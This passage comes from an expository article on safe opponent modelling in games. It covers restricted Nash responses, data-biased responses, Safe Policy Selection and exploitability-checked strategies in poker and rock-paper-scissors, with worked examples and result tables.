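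In rock-paper-scissors, with the rock-leaning player as the model and p = 0.75, the response is again rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. It earns 0.167 from the model and loses 0.333 to the free opponent, for an average of

0.75 × 0.167 − 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.042.

Playing paper every time would average 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.0625, and mixing evenly would average zero. The same response is right for any p between 2/3 and 8/9. Below 2/3, the free opponent can play rock rarely enough to offset the model's excess of rock, so the modeller should mix evenly. Above 8/9, the modeller should always play paper.

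Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response. In hands where the opponent is free, it exploits the response as much as possible, so the modeller earns the value of the game minus the response's exploitability. A strategy that is no more exploitable would do at least as well in those hands. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the restricted response is a best response there.

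Computing the restricted response requires solving for only one equilibrium, which took less than a day for their version of Texas hold'em. They chose p for each target so that the response's exploitability was about 0.1 small bets per hand. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages are over all eight opponents, including the target.

| Target | CFR5 against target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
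|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparbot | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The restricted responses gave up much of the profit against the two weakest programs, but won far more from every target than CFR5 did. Their averages are less impressive compared with CFR5's average of 56, so a modeller that does not know which opponent it faces would gain little by picking one restricted response and keeping it.

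The trade-off can be very favourable when the model is right. Li and Huang found that in Leduc hold'em, against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain and was only 6% as exploitable.

### Trust that grows with the data

Using a single value of p assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. But a poker modeller sees many of the opponent's early decisions and may never see some of the later ones. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested how restricted Nash responses perform when observations are uneven in this way. Their opponent was a slightly over-aggressive program that could lose at most 0.028 small bets a hand in their simplified version of Texas hold'em.

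With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. This was partly because the model assumed the opponent would call in any situation missing from the records. Even with a million games, high values of p led to overfitting, with the response improving against the model but doing worse against the real opponent. A million games of the opponent playing itself were useless, because it avoided many situations that a different player could force it into.

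Their alternative, the data-biased response, sets a separate p at each information set according to how often the opponent has acted there. One version raises p steadily over the first ten observations. If the maximum p is 0.9, three observations give 0.27 and ten or more give 0.9. With no observations, p is 0, so the modeller prepares for the worst instead of assuming the opponent will call.

Johanson and Bowling tested this version with 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million observed games, and found it useful at every amount. With 100 or 1,000 games, it gained very little over equilibrium play, but it was also only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum p was below 1. It could also learn from games the program played against itself. A version that jumped to the maximum p after a single observation still overfitted, so missing situations were not the only problem.

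These tests gave the modeller more information than a real match would, because every record showed both players' cards, even when the hand ended in a fold.

Another version sets p to n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. Johanson and Bowling show that this is equivalent to starting with up to s imaginary observations, as in the Dirichlet model, but letting an adversary choose them. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose s = 10 and the opponent's moves stay close to the earlier frequencies of 0.525 for rock, 0.225 for paper and 0.25 for scissors. The modeller plays each move a third of the time for the first 17 observations. It then plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds until it has 80 observations, and paper every time after that.

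### Risking past winnings

The methods so far limit the risk in each round separately. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, instead adjusts the limit as the match goes on. It lets any opponent modeller recommend a move and plays the ε-safe strategy that follows the recommendation most closely. After each round, it updates the risk budget:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + V(t) − r.

V(t) is the expected score of the modeller's mixed strategy against the move the opponent made, and r is the value of the game. The budget therefore grows when the modeller does better than equilibrium play and shrinks when it does worse. The term f(t) is a small allowance that lets the modeller take some risk before it has won anything. In rock-paper-scissors, f(t) = 1/t.

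The budget in the first round is 1, so the modeller can play paper outright. If the opponent plays scissors, the budget falls to 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. If the opponent plays rock, it rises to 2.5, enough to follow the model freely for the next three rounds even if every prediction is wrong. The modeller's expected loss, averaged over its own random choices, can never exceed the total of its allowances. These add up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, and the average loss per round approaches zero as the match gets longer.

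McCracken and Bowling applied this rule to each of the 24 other rock-paper-scissors programs. They also tried Hedge, an algorithm that switches between the program's recommendation and random play according to how well each has done. The table shows some of the total scores over 24 matches of 1,000 rounds.

| Program | Unmodified | With Safe Policy Selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
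| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Knucklehead | −5,810 | 154 | −550 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

Safe Policy Selection significantly improved 15 of the programs and made none significantly worse, while Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs. Safe Policy Selection mainly prevents losses, so it can't make a bad modeller good. With it, Peterbot stopped losing heavily but still won almost nothing.

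A stricter aim is to exploit the opponent without ever expecting to earn less than the value of the game. In their paper on DBBR, Ganzfried and Sandholm argued that this is impossible. Suppose a modeller has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a game with a value of zero, and risks $1 a round for the next 50 because its winnings would cover the losses. If the opponent was playing an equilibrium strategy and the modeller was just lucky, the modeller's expected winnings so far were zero, and taking the risk can make its expected total negative.

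The objection doesn't apply to winnings that come from the opponent's mistakes. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) reversed their earlier conclusion with algorithms that risk only such winnings. Suppose a variant of rock-paper-scissors also lets the opponent pass, which always loses it 1 point. If it passes once, an equilibrium player gains that point without relying on luck. The modeller can then play paper for one round instead of randomizing, and still expect to at least break even overall.

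In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can't make this kind of mistake, because every move earns zero on average against an even mixture. A modeller that accepts no expected loss must therefore always mix evenly, including against a player who always plays rock. McCracken and Bowling's allowance avoids this problem by accepting a small risk. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a modeller that also accepts a very small expected risk in repeated zero-sum games can exploit weak strategies by combining equilibrium play with a learning algorithm similar in aim to Hedge.

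*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out that safe exploitation has succeeded mainly in small games with known equilibria. In no-limit Texas hold'em, programs have to work from a simplified version of the game, so they have no exact equilibrium to fall back on.

### Choosing among prepared responses

A modeller can also prepare several robust responses before a match and choose among them as results come in. Johanson and colleagues prepared responses to four programs and used UCB1, a standard algorithm, to choose among them during the match. UCB1 adds a bonus to each option's average winnings so far, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. They compared a set of four best responses with a set of four restricted responses in matches of 1,000 hands.

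Both sets of responses won more on average than CFR5 against the four programs. The best responses had a higher average only because of their winnings against A80, and they did worse than CFR5 against the other three. The more realistic test used two competition programs unrelated to the four. The restricted responses won more than CFR5 against these, while the best responses did poorly.

Luck makes it hard to find the right response in such a short match. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single hand at about 6 small bets. If each response gets 250 hands, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.54 small bets a hand, which is larger than most of the real differences between the restricted responses. The program will therefore often choose the wrong response, but it loses much less from that mistake if the responses are robust.

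Bard et al. (2013) also prepare a portfolio of robust responses in advance and choose among them during play. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) cites such portfolios alongside methods that keep a posterior over the opponent's strategy.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

Some safety guarantees depend on the model. For example, in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues keep a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true strategy with high probability, so the modeller is safe with high probability. Li and Huang instead calculate the exploitability of every complete strategy before playing it.

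The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It acts on a difference from equilibrium only when the whole confidence interval for the opponent's frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. For example, if the equilibrium strategy raises 40% of the time and the interval for the opponent runs from 58% to 82%, the program models the opponent as raising 58% of the time, the smallest difference that fits the evidence. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p, calculates how much each would lose to its worst opponent, and discards any whose loss exceeds a fixed limit.

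Li and Huang tested this method on 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, in matches of 800 hands. Once play had settled, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that does not exploit at all until its winnings confirm a weakness, then exploits fully. That rule never began exploiting any of the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions. A second alternative used the same model but switched at random between equilibrium play and a best response. Its exploitability was 2.04 chips a hand, almost 14 times the budget.

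A wrong model can reduce this program's winnings but can't make it exceed its budget. Li and Huang present this as a departure from earlier methods, though McCracken and Bowling's rule also limits the strategy itself, whatever the model predicts. The budget applies to each hand and doesn't shrink after losses. At about 0.15 chips a hand, an opponent that always found the best counter-strategy could win an average of 120 chips over 800 hands. The check also requires computing an exact best response to each candidate strategy, which is practical only in fairly small games.

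Guo applies the same kind of limit to exploration. Going to a showdown just to see the opponent's cards can be risky, so Guo restricts such probes to strategies whose worst-case value stays above a chosen floor. The modeller picks a probe that takes every hand to a showdown unless the opponent folds. How often the opponent should hold each card at that point is known, so the modeller can subtract how often each card appears at showdown to work out how often the opponent folds it.

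For some situations, no strategy that keeps the full equilibrium guarantee can collect this evidence. The modeller then has to accept a lower guaranteed minimum, and each further reduction gives at most as much extra access to those situations as the one before. In one test with a million hands against an opponent that folds too often after the last card, Guo's method raised the guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692. The lower minimum holds against any opponent, but what the modeller learns from the probes is reliable only if the opponent keeps the same strategy during data collection.
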